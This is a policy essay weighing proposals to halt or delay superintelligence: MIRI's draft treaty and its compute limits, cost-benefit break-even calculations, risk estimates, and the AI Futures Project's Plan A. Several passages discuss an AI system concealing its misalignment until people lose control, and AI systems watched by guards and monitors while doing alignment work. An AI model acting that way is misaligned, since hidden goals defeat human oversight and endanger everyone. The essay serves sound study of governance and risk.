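The four claims that Barrett and colleagues identify must all be true for the catastrophe to happen. To be 90 per cent sure of the catastrophe, a person would have to be about 97 per cent sure of each claim, assuming the earlier ones were true, since 0.974⁴ is about 0.9. Someone who gave misalignment a 50 per cent chance and the other three claims 90 per cent each would get 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 36 per cent.

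The evidence does not seem strong enough for MIRI's figure. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes, the AI governance researcher Rose Hadshar concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned power-seeking posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. The examples of misbehaviour since then have strengthened the case that developers lack full control, but they have not established what goals a superintelligence would have.

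Browne's comparison with the first nuclear test suggests that advocates may not need so much confidence. Some scientists feared that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and they went ahead only after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Nobody has a similar calculation for superintelligence. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developers, though it does not show that the risk is high.

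### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI published in November 2025 and later revised, turns the argument into fifteen articles. Under the first, members may not develop superintelligence or let anyone in their jurisdiction do so. They must also prevent activities that "materially advance" towards it, because nobody knows how much further progress would be too much. If a developer trains a model above the limits without permission, members presume the developer is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to prove intent.

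The limits on training depend on the premise that nobody understands these models well. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore use training compute as a proxy:

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report the code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
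| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exceptions such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. Training the model with 100 billion parameters described earlier would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the maximum. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models but could not substantially improve them.

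Members would also have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of that size would therefore be a slow way to train a large new model, but it could exceed the limit on further training of an existing model in about ten weeks.

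Capping compute would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. One discovery, the transformer design behind today's language models, reduced the requirement by a factor of about seven. The draft therefore restricts research on more capable or efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips, but allows research on specific applications such as drug discovery. In his talk, Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

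The proposal calls for a coalition because a single developer could be enough to cause the catastrophe. Scher and colleagues think that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China stopped together but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. The two countries would therefore start the coalition and bring in as many others as possible. They would be the first members of its executive council, which would act only by consensus.

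This arrangement reflects where the power lies, but because the council has to approve short-notice inspections of suspicious sites by consensus, either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Each could still rely on its own intelligence services. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, avoids this problem with a 15-member council that approves inspections by majority vote. The United States and China might well find that harder to accept.

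Countries that stayed outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Given credible evidence that a country or company was trying to build superintelligence, any member could take "protective actions" against it, whether or not the country had joined. Members would normally try sanctions and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council first. As a last resort, they could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They could not annex territory or change a government, and they would have to stop once the threat had gone.

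These powers make sense only if it would be too late to act once somebody had built a superintelligence. The book's draft treaty compares the danger from a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. Members would promise not to treat protective actions as provocation, but a country outside the agreement would not have made that promise and might retaliate.

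According to MIRI's *Summary*, a member could leave after 12 months' notice, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. The agreement would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest that members might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and a single monitored project was ready to proceed cautiously.

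### What the drafters concede

In mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt development. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, but they think this could change if leaders came to understand the danger. MIRI suggests that a crisis or a near miss might prompt rapid action. It proposes that the two countries start with a much smaller step, a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels and notify each other of large training runs before negotiating limits.

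New development methods are a more fundamental problem. Scher and colleagues believed that their draft would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", which meant late 2025. By their estimate of progress, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP a year later would produce a model about as capable as one that previously needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the amount the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. The draft allows its technical body to lower the limits, but each year of delay would make the necessary reductions larger. A different approach to AI that needed few specialised chips could make controls on chips ineffective.

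The draft also focuses on the training of new models, on the grounds that running the models of August 2025 did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. The mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 makes that judgement harder to defend. If existing models can substantially speed up AI research, inspectors would need to monitor how people use them, and Scher and colleagues say this would require more invasive measures.

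### If one premise is weaker

Suppose alignment is hard but researchers could solve it in ten years, while companies could build superintelligence in three. A prohibition would then be necessary for at least seven years. It would have to cover every country throughout, because a developer that finished in the fourth year would still cause the catastrophe. But a permanent ban would not be justified.

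The AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 fits this version of the premise. According to Axios, its researchers think people cannot stave off superintelligence but can slow it down enough to prepare. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but are not confident it would be enough. They prefer an agreement that allows for a long halt, since leaders could later decide that a shorter one was acceptable.

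Restrictions on research would matter even in a temporary halt. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, it would be about 59,000 times smaller after ten years. A model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would then need about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, which a single H100 could perform in about five hours. A ten-year cap on compute without limits on research would therefore be nearly useless by the end.

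A halt could also slow alignment research. Some AI companies hope to have AI systems do much of that research, and a halt would prevent the companies from building more capable systems. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to help might not solve the problem quickly, and that developers might not be able to trust the systems' work. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them would be more dangerous.

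If the chance of misalignment is only 50%, the case for a prohibition weakens less than the case that states would willingly comply with it. In *Book Review*, a LessWrong reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is less confident than they are, but still thinks that everyone would probably die and that building superintelligence under present conditions is highly unwise. But Browne's claim that no state has an interest in building superintelligence would no longer be true for a government that saw a reasonable chance of controlling it, so the treaty would need stronger enforcement.

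Barrett and colleagues' restatement of the book includes the assumption that a system would conceal its misalignment until people had lost control. If people could instead stop a misaligned superintelligence, or would get a clear warning before losing control, states could agree on a trigger and wait for it before imposing the strictest limits.

The premise that one developer anywhere is enough could be too strong in the short term, because few countries have the chips and expertise. An agreement between the United States and China might then suffice for the couple of years that Scher and colleagues think other countries would need to catch up. During that time, the two countries would have little reason to attack data centres elsewhere.

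## If the risk is real but uncertain

Many people who want limits on AI are much less sure of disaster than Yudkowsky and Soares. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent expects superintelligence to go well, but may still want governments to slow it down, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn. Whether slowing it down is reasonable depends on how much of the risk the limits would remove and what their drawbacks would be.

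Limits pay when

*p* × *r* > *k* + *h*

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe without limits, and *r* is the share of that risk the limits would remove. *k* is the loss from delay, and *h* is the harm the limits themselves risk causing, for example by helping a dictatorship. Both *k* and *h* are fractions of the total value a catastrophe would destroy.

Suppose, for illustration, that limits would remove 30 per cent of the risk and that their two drawbacks together would lose 1 per cent of the value at stake. For someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent, the limits are worth 15 per cent of that value, far more than the 1 per cent lost. At a risk of 10 per cent they are worth 3 per cent, which is still enough. At 1 per cent they are worth only 0.3 per cent, which is too little. The break-even risk is 1/0.3, or about 3.3 per cent.

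Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, complained in 2026 that advocates sometimes talk as though restraint would be worthwhile even if the risk were 1 per cent or less. With these numbers, it would not be worthwhile. But someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent could still support less burdensome limits. If the burden came to 0.2 per cent, the limits would break even at a risk of about 0.7 per cent.

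People dispute all of these inputs. In an example of two countries racing, Carlsmith supposes that slowing down together would cut the risk of extinction from 50 per cent to 10, which makes *r* 0.8. With costs of 1 per cent, limits that effective would be worthwhile at any risk above 1.25 per cent. A critic who expects widespread cheating might put *r* at 0.05, in which case the risk would have to exceed 20 per cent for limits to be worthwhile.

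### Where the estimates come from

The common figure of about 10 per cent comes from surveys of AI researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest in the autumn of 2023 and published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 replied, or about 15 per cent.

The survey randomly assigned people to different wordings of a question about human extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of power by humanity. Those asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause this gave a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16 per cent. Those asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause it gave a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 19 per cent. A third wording, which covered only the next 100 years, had a median of 5 per cent.

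The familiar 10 per cent is therefore the answer to the second question, which is narrower than the first. Any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is also one caused by AI, so the second answer should not be higher. The difference suggests that many respondents did not have a settled estimate. Their timelines were also sensitive to wording. The median date by which machines had an even chance of beating humans at every task was 2047, but for automating every occupation it was 2116.

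Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. This is good evidence that the worry is common among researchers, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

Other methods give lower estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists debated for months with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Afterwards, the median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Both figures are below the break-even point in the example, though the specialists' figure is only just below it.

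More recently, in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. He judged current models to be low-risk, so his estimate depends on what companies build next. It is more alarming than the survey's 10 per cent because it covers only ten years. Hubinger studies these models for a living, but the estimate is one person's judgement.

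### Whether such numbers can guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who see AI as a normal technology, think governments should not rely on any of these figures. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argue that a probability needs some basis that people who disagree can check. Insurers use the frequency of past accidents, and astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid using physics. There is no set of past cases that resembles extinction by AI, and nobody has a comparable theory of AI, so estimates of the risk rest on personal judgement.

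Forecasters can earn trust with a good record on other questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that success at predicting elections or wars is little evidence of skill at predicting an unprecedented event, and that it is nearly impossible to check anyone's skill at estimating very small risks. A forecaster who said 1 per cent when the truth was one in a million would receive almost no penalty under the usual scoring rules.

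They also object on grounds of legitimacy, arguing that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible.

One reply is that a government that lets companies build superintelligence without limits is acting as if *p* × *r* were smaller than *k* + *h*, even if it refuses to state a number. Scott Alexander defended probabilities for one-off events in an essay published a few months before Narayanan and Kapoor's. He argued that they express the same thing as words like "unlikely", but more clearly.

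A government does not need to know the risk precisely, only whether it is above the break-even point. For cheap limits, that point is so low that most estimates exceed it. The judgement is harder for expensive limits. If they break even at 3.3 per cent, the superforecasters' and surveyed researchers' estimates fall on opposite sides of that figure, and nobody has a reliable way to decide between them. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much stronger against a worldwide prohibition than against, say, a duty to report large training runs.

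Carlsmith answers the point about legitimacy. If a private company wants to take a meaningful risk of killing everyone, he thinks it reasonable to demand a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power stations and commercial aircraft. Some reasonable people also reject the developers' belief that they can control superintelligence, and everyone else bears the risk if that belief is wrong. Carlsmith also suggests that people who dismiss the danger as speculative should consider what would change their minds, and what they would then think of restraint.

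### What delay would cost

The loss from delay, *k*, is large if superintelligence would bring great wealth or longer lives. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, examined this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes people 10 per cent richer each year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Society can stop whenever it likes and keep the wealth it has gained.

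Jones sets the value of a year of life at about six times what a person consumes in a year. If each doubling of income improves life by the same amount, the value of life is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today. Another year of AI adds 0.1 to this value but carries a 1 per cent risk of losing it all. Continuing is therefore worthwhile until the value reaches 10, which takes 40 years. By then people would be about 55 times richer, but there would be a one in three chance that humanity had died out along the way.

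The result is very different if the only change is that extra money loses its value faster as people get richer. Suppose the value of life is 7 − 1/*c*. This also starts at 6, but no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Society should then stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent. Someone who puts the total risk at 10 per cent would accept the gamble in the first case and refuse it in the second.

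Longer lives make the gamble more attractive, because the value of each additional year falls more slowly than the value of each additional dollar. Jones finds that if AI also halved death rates, even cautious people would accept an extinction risk of around 25 per cent.

But in Jones's model, society can only continue developing AI or stop for good, and waiting does nothing to make AI safer. Most advocates of a slowdown want more time because they think it would reduce the risk. The model is therefore a better argument against a permanent ban than against a delay. Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), is more favourable to caution. American regulators typically value preventing one death at about $10 million. By that standard, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than annual American GDP per person.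 Jones concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year on reducing the risk could be justified even without counting the benefits to future generations.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the danger widely known, argues that a long delay would be a mistake for people alive today. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone alive will die eventually and safe superintelligence might let them live far longer. As Carlsmith summarises the paper, delay is worthwhile only while it reduces the risk from superintelligence faster than people die of other causes, even if the risk starts at 99 per cent. On most of Bostrom's assumptions, the best delay is a few years at most, and it comes once developers have the most advanced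 systems they can make safe.

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and so a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. Carlsmith objects that about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die annually, which is 0.75 per cent. Carlsmith's figure seems better for a short delay, since the harm depends on how many people would die while they waited. He also doubts that Bostrom's model captures what people want. It implies that they should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, but hardly anybody is.

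Carlsmith's larger objection is that Bostrom counts only people alive now. He thinks it would be a glaring moral omission to ignore future generations, whose existence depends on civilisation surviving. He puts the risk of something other than AI destroying civilisation, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, at roughly 0.1 per cent a year. Another year of delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests counted. Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily achieve that reduction each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

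The table applies the rule to these rates, assuming that a ten-year delay would remove 30 per cent of the risk and do no other harm, and that safe superintelligence would end all the other dangers. It also accounts for the possibility that people who die while waiting lose nothing, because superintelligence would have killed them anyway.

| Whose survival counts | Yearly risk from other causes | Lost during ten years of delay | Risk from AI at which the delay breaks even |
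|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisation, by Carlsmith's estimate | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| People alive now, by Carlsmith's estimate | 0.75% | 7% | 21% |
| People alive now, by Bostrom's estimate | 2.5% | 22% | 49% |

Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent could therefore support a ten-year delay for the sake of future generations, but not for their own sake. If researchers could achieve the same reduction in three years, the middle figure would fall from 21 per cent to 7, and the same person would personally gain from the delay too. How quickly research makes AI safer matters more here than the initial risk.

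The other dangers may also change during a delay. Carlsmith's biggest doubt about delay is that AI could make biological weapons easier to build, which would make waiting more dangerous each year. But less advanced AI tools might help defend against those weapons. Because waiting always has some downside, he warns against requiring something close to proof of safety before resuming.

### Building the brakes

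People who are unsure about the risk can support something between strict limits now and no limits at all. Carlsmith argues for "building the brakes", meaning acquiring the ability to stop AI development if stronger evidence shows that stopping is necessary. He thinks the case for having that ability is quite strong, even for someone who would not want to use it yet.

To see why, suppose, as in the earlier example, that limits remove 30 per cent of the risk and cost 1 per cent. Suppose also that better evidence will arrive in time, showing either that the risk is 50 per cent or that it is negligible. Someone who now puts the risk at 10 per cent must think there is a one in five chance that the evidence will show it is 50 per cent, while for someone who puts it at 1 per cent that chance must be one in 50.

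| Present estimate of the risk | Gain from limits now | Gain from limits only after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 14% |
| 10% | 2% | 2.8% |
| 1% | −0.7% | 0.28% |

Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent should oppose limits now but give up as much as 0.28 per cent of the value at stake for the ability to impose them later. Someone who puts it at 10 per cent gains from either option, but gains more by preparing and waiting, as long as the preparations take less than 0.8 per cent of that value. People with very different estimates of the risk can therefore support the same preparations.

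Waiting for evidence of danger before imposing limits works only if the evidence arrives while people can still act on it. If a misaligned system would hide its misalignment, as Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours it might, waiting for clear signs is risky. Triggering limits based on what AI systems can do would be safer than triggering them based on how the systems behave, though it would also stop some harmless systems.

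The means to slow or stop AI development would also have to exist before anyone needed them. Within a country, Carlsmith has in mind something like aircraft licensing. Before each potentially dangerous step, a company would make a safety case to an independent regulator, which could approve or reject it. Between countries, the obvious thing to control is computing hardware, because the most advanced chips depend on a handful of companies and large data centres are hard to hide. Carlsmith suggests that states could even build approved data centres where rivals could easily attack them, so that each state had some assurance if the agreement broke down.

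Carlsmith doubts that international limits on AI could hold for decades, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. If the leading developer paused and progress elsewhere continued at its recent rate, a secret project with a tenth of its compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. But progress would probably slow during a pause, since researchers would have less compute for experiments. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition controlling compute could be reasonably confident of delaying the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, which would also be the most useful years for safety research.

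He worries more than many advocates do about *h*, the harm from the limits themselves. An aviation regulator can approve aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers can go on competing. No equally neutral body exists for the United States and China. To judge whether an American system was safe, international inspectors might need to see how it worked, and the American government would assume that some of them would tell China. The rival projects could merge, or one country could become strong enough to impose restraint on the rest, but either would concentrate a great deal of power. Limits could also cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states.

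A modest chance of such an outcome can reverse the result for people with middling estimates of the risk. Suppose limits carried a 5 per cent chance of bringing about a permanent dictatorship, and that this would be half as bad as extinction. Then *h* would be 2.5 per cent. If *k* were 1 per cent and the limits removed 30 per cent of the risk, they would break even at a risk of about 12 per cent, and someone who put the risk at 10 per cent should oppose them. But only the chance of dictatorship that the limits add should count, because an unrestrained race might also end with one company or government in control.

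Carlsmith concludes that restraint deserves serious effort, but that advocates should be ready to reject particular versions of it, even if some danger from misalignment remains. He also disagrees with people who would give up technical alignment work and campaign only for a ban, because if restraint lasts just a few years, somebody has to use that time to make AI safer.

### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, is a detailed attempt to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while keeping both *k* and *h* small. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it simply assumes the government does what the project recommends. Other countries, by contrast, follow their own interests and try to thwart the United States when it suits them, according to *Introducing Plan A* by Scott Alexander, who wrote some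 of the scenario's text.

Kokotajlo himself thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues, and his median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. But someone who thinks the risk is much lower could still support the plan, because most uses of AI would continue.

The scenario begins with a deal that does not require the two countries to trust each other. Alexander describes three steps:

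1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
2. They establish where all the existing chips are.
3. They move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, which each side's auditors can inspect.

China has a reason to accept limits beyond fear of the technology, since it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. The project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. The second estimate determines how long the slowdown can safely last. *Additional research for plan a* acknowledges that the project's researchers had different intuitions about secret programmes and remain substantially uncertain.

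The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would stop all research using large amounts of compute for about six months in 2029. Outside that pause, one group of data centres would run approved models for customers, including chatbots, most AI agents and the systems that control robots. People could still use AI privately for ordinary purposes if the model is behind the frontier. A second group would train new models and run experiments, under much closer inspection because recursive self-improvement could begin there. Technology companies would still own and operate both groups.

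From the early 2030s, the two governments gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as good as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems work on alignment inside sealed data centres, while guards and other AI systems watch them. If they do not solve alignment, the pause can continue indefinitely.

The scenario delays hardly any of AI's economic benefits. The American economy is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2033, and countries agree to cap growth at one doubling a year. Only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2037, but the government pays everyone a dividend. Alexander argues that cancer cures would arrive in 2035, far sooner than most critics of slowing down expect. If that were right, *k* would be tiny. But this holds only if expert-level AI could transform the economy that quickly. If it could not, *k* would be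 larger, because more of the benefits would have to wait for superintelligence.

The plan's two main goals are to prevent loss of control and to prevent extreme concentration of power. Its chief method for the second is to publish nearly all frontier research, or "everything but the model weights" (the trained numbers that make up a model), as Kokotajlo put it to Axios. Anyone could also buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments there.

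Requiring developers to publish their training methods would work against concentrated power. Companies in many countries could catch up, so no single company would control the best AI. Outsiders could see how developers trained each model, which would make it very hard to give a model a hidden loyalty to a company or a president. Publication would also weaken the motive to race, since a company that found a better method would have to share it at once.

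This avoids Carlsmith's problem of inspectors leaking secrets, because there would be few secrets left. He regards sharing as one solution but expects national security agencies to resist it, especially in the leading country. The project also expects opposition from leading AI companies and much of the American executive branch. Sharing would also help secret programmes. By the project's very rough estimate, about 67 per cent of advances in algorithms would reach them under full publication, compared with 14 per cent if researchers and auditors had to stay inside a sealed site. The project accepts this because it fears bad regulation more than secret programmes, and it thinks outside experts would catch mistakes that a few officials would miss.

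A reader who commented on the announcement objected that a government would probably not leave superintelligence to private companies if it really believed the technology was coming and was this dangerous. It could nationalise the companies, and the public might well approve. The state would then control the most powerful AI systems, which would defeat the plan's second goal.

If the deal collapsed, the chips built over ten years would let the race resume much faster than before, so the plan makes the build-up reversible. Each side could hold a switch that disabled the other's new data centres. Alternatively, both could build in third countries, for example the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. Each could then destroy the other's data centres without killing anyone or attacking its territory.

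The final step is the hardest to accept for anyone who doubts that researchers can solve alignment. Around 2040, once developers are very certain that their systems are aligned, governments give those systems final authority over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, while people still make policy. Superintelligence follows soon after. Alexander considers the date a narrative convenience and would let the systems take until 2100 if they said they needed that long.

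Even the plan's supporters consider it dangerous. According to 80,000 Hours, the authors think there is a 5 to 20 per cent chance that something like it will happen, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does. If the risk without the plan is 50 per cent, the plan removes at least 70 per cent of that risk. Someone who puts the risk without the plan at 10 per cent cannot use Kokotajlo's figure, which is higher than their estimate for an unrestrained race. But if they thought the plan would remove the same share of the risk, it would be worth up to 7 per cent of the value at stake.

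The scenario also includes a longer halt, called Plan S, which one author described in an online discussion as a serious proposal that "might even be better". Alexander gives four reasons for not waiting much longer than a decade or two. Arms control agreements tend to collapse, as the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia did when it expired in 2026. Secret programmes would have more time to succeed, and cheaper hardware would eventually let small groups train dangerous models. The fourth reason, which is the one behind *k*, is that the risks from pandemics and nuclear war would keep accumulating while alignment research lowered the risk from AI, until waiting was more dangerous than going ahead.

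## If superintelligence is far off or its date unknown

Plan A assumes that companies would otherwise build superintelligence around 2030. Many people expect it decades later, and others, such as Yudkowsky, think nobody can give a date. People who are confident that superintelligence is at least 30 years away can reasonably ask why governments should act now. But anyone who does not know the date cannot rule out 2029, and so shares some of the reasons to hurry with people who have short timelines.

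### What the pace of progress shows

The best-known measure of AI progress is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined it as how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on mainly software tasks and gave the same tasks to models. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year. If that continued, models would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in the autumn of 2028.

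Time horizons do not give a date for superintelligence. A model that could complete year-long programming tasks half the time might still be worse than people at many other things, and nobody knows what horizon would mean it outperformed them at everything. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used time horizons to forecast a more modest milestone, when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. They wrote that it was unclear what horizon even this required, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

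Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, which makes it easier to train models to do them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's November update included some of this harder-to-check work. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

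The horizons themselves are uncertain. Early in 2026, METR estimated one model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The rate of growth is more reliable. When the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent (2026, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*). But equal multiples of task length are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

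AI performance at work may also lag far behind performance on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. The extrapolation implied that the best models in September could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent success, while the company data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. If both measures doubled every 3.6 months, real work would be about two years behind the tests. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay. However, some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse than they are.

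Forecasters who follow this evidence closely keep changing their dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected AI to be able to replace a company's researchers in 2027, earlier than Kokotajlo's previous median. They were influenced most by METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up as large as the one in that assessment had been below 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model.

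The evidence makes it hard to be confident that superintelligence is decades away, but does not show that it is close. Advocates who do not want their case to depend on a date give three reasons for acting early: treaties take years to negotiate, monitoring may become harder, and banning something distant would sacrifice little.

### How long a treaty takes

The START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to the draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. The two countries signed it in 1991, and it took effect in 1994.

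Suppose someone thinks superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 30 years. If governments began negotiating today and needed 12 years to bring a treaty into effect, there would be a 40 per cent chance of superintelligence arriving first. Each year of delay in starting would add about 3 percentage points. But for someone who is sure that superintelligence is at least 30 years away, starting today has no advantage over starting in ten years.

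Treaties can also be much quicker. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came only two years after the Vienna Convention of 1985. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, was signed less than three months after negotiations opened. If an AI treaty took two years, the person in the example would put the chance of it coming too late at only 7 per cent.

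States agreed on the Montreal Protocol quickly, partly because they had already settled the goal and the research they needed in the Vienna Convention. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has no equivalent for AI, likewise existed for more than a decade before it took on new work under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Lead times are therefore a good reason to set up a framework and an inspectorate early, but a weaker reason to impose strict limits early.

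On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares advise against small first steps that only preserve the option of stopping later. They describe the situation as already out of hand and doubt that it will become much clearer before it is too late. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off has no reason to accept this view.

### Whether monitoring will get harder

At present, inspectors could watch large AI projects fairly easily. Miotti notes that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to map the construction of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. But as algorithms and chips improve, he expects superintelligence to take fewer resources to build, perhaps so few that terrorists could do it.

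How soon that happens depends on how much compute superintelligence needs, which nobody knows. Suppose it would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods, and that the requirement falls by two-thirds every year, as Scher and colleagues estimate for AI in general. Sixteen H100s, the most that their draft agreement leaves unmonitored in one place, can perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. The requirement would fall to that level after nine years, or after about 17 if it were 10³² FLOP today. Better chips would shorten both periods.

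If superintelligence is distant because it needs enormous amounts of compute, governments have longer before monitoring large data centres stops working. If it is distant because researchers are missing an idea, governments may have less time, since the idea might work on a small cluster of ordinary chips. In that case, such monitoring might never have been the right approach.

A cap on training compute would be equally hard to enforce in 2036 whether states signed it in 2027 or 2035, unless the treaty also slowed research on better algorithms and chips. One part of the argument for signing early does hold for people with long timelines, which is that chips are easier to register before they spread, and each year of waiting leaves more of them to find. The book's draft treaty gives members 120 days to locate every large cluster and move it to a declared site.

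### What an early ban would cost

A ban on superintelligence alone should have few downsides while nobody is close to building it. But nobody knows which research leads there, so a ban that inspectors can enforce has to cover more than superintelligence itself. A cap on training compute affects useful systems long before superintelligence. Dozens of existing models exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

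Finke notes that AI would still improve under such a cap, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same compute. At Scher and colleagues' rate, a useful model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under a cap of 10²⁴ after a little over four years. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 would see that delay as a pure loss. The MIRI draft would lengthen the delay because it also restricts research on algorithms.

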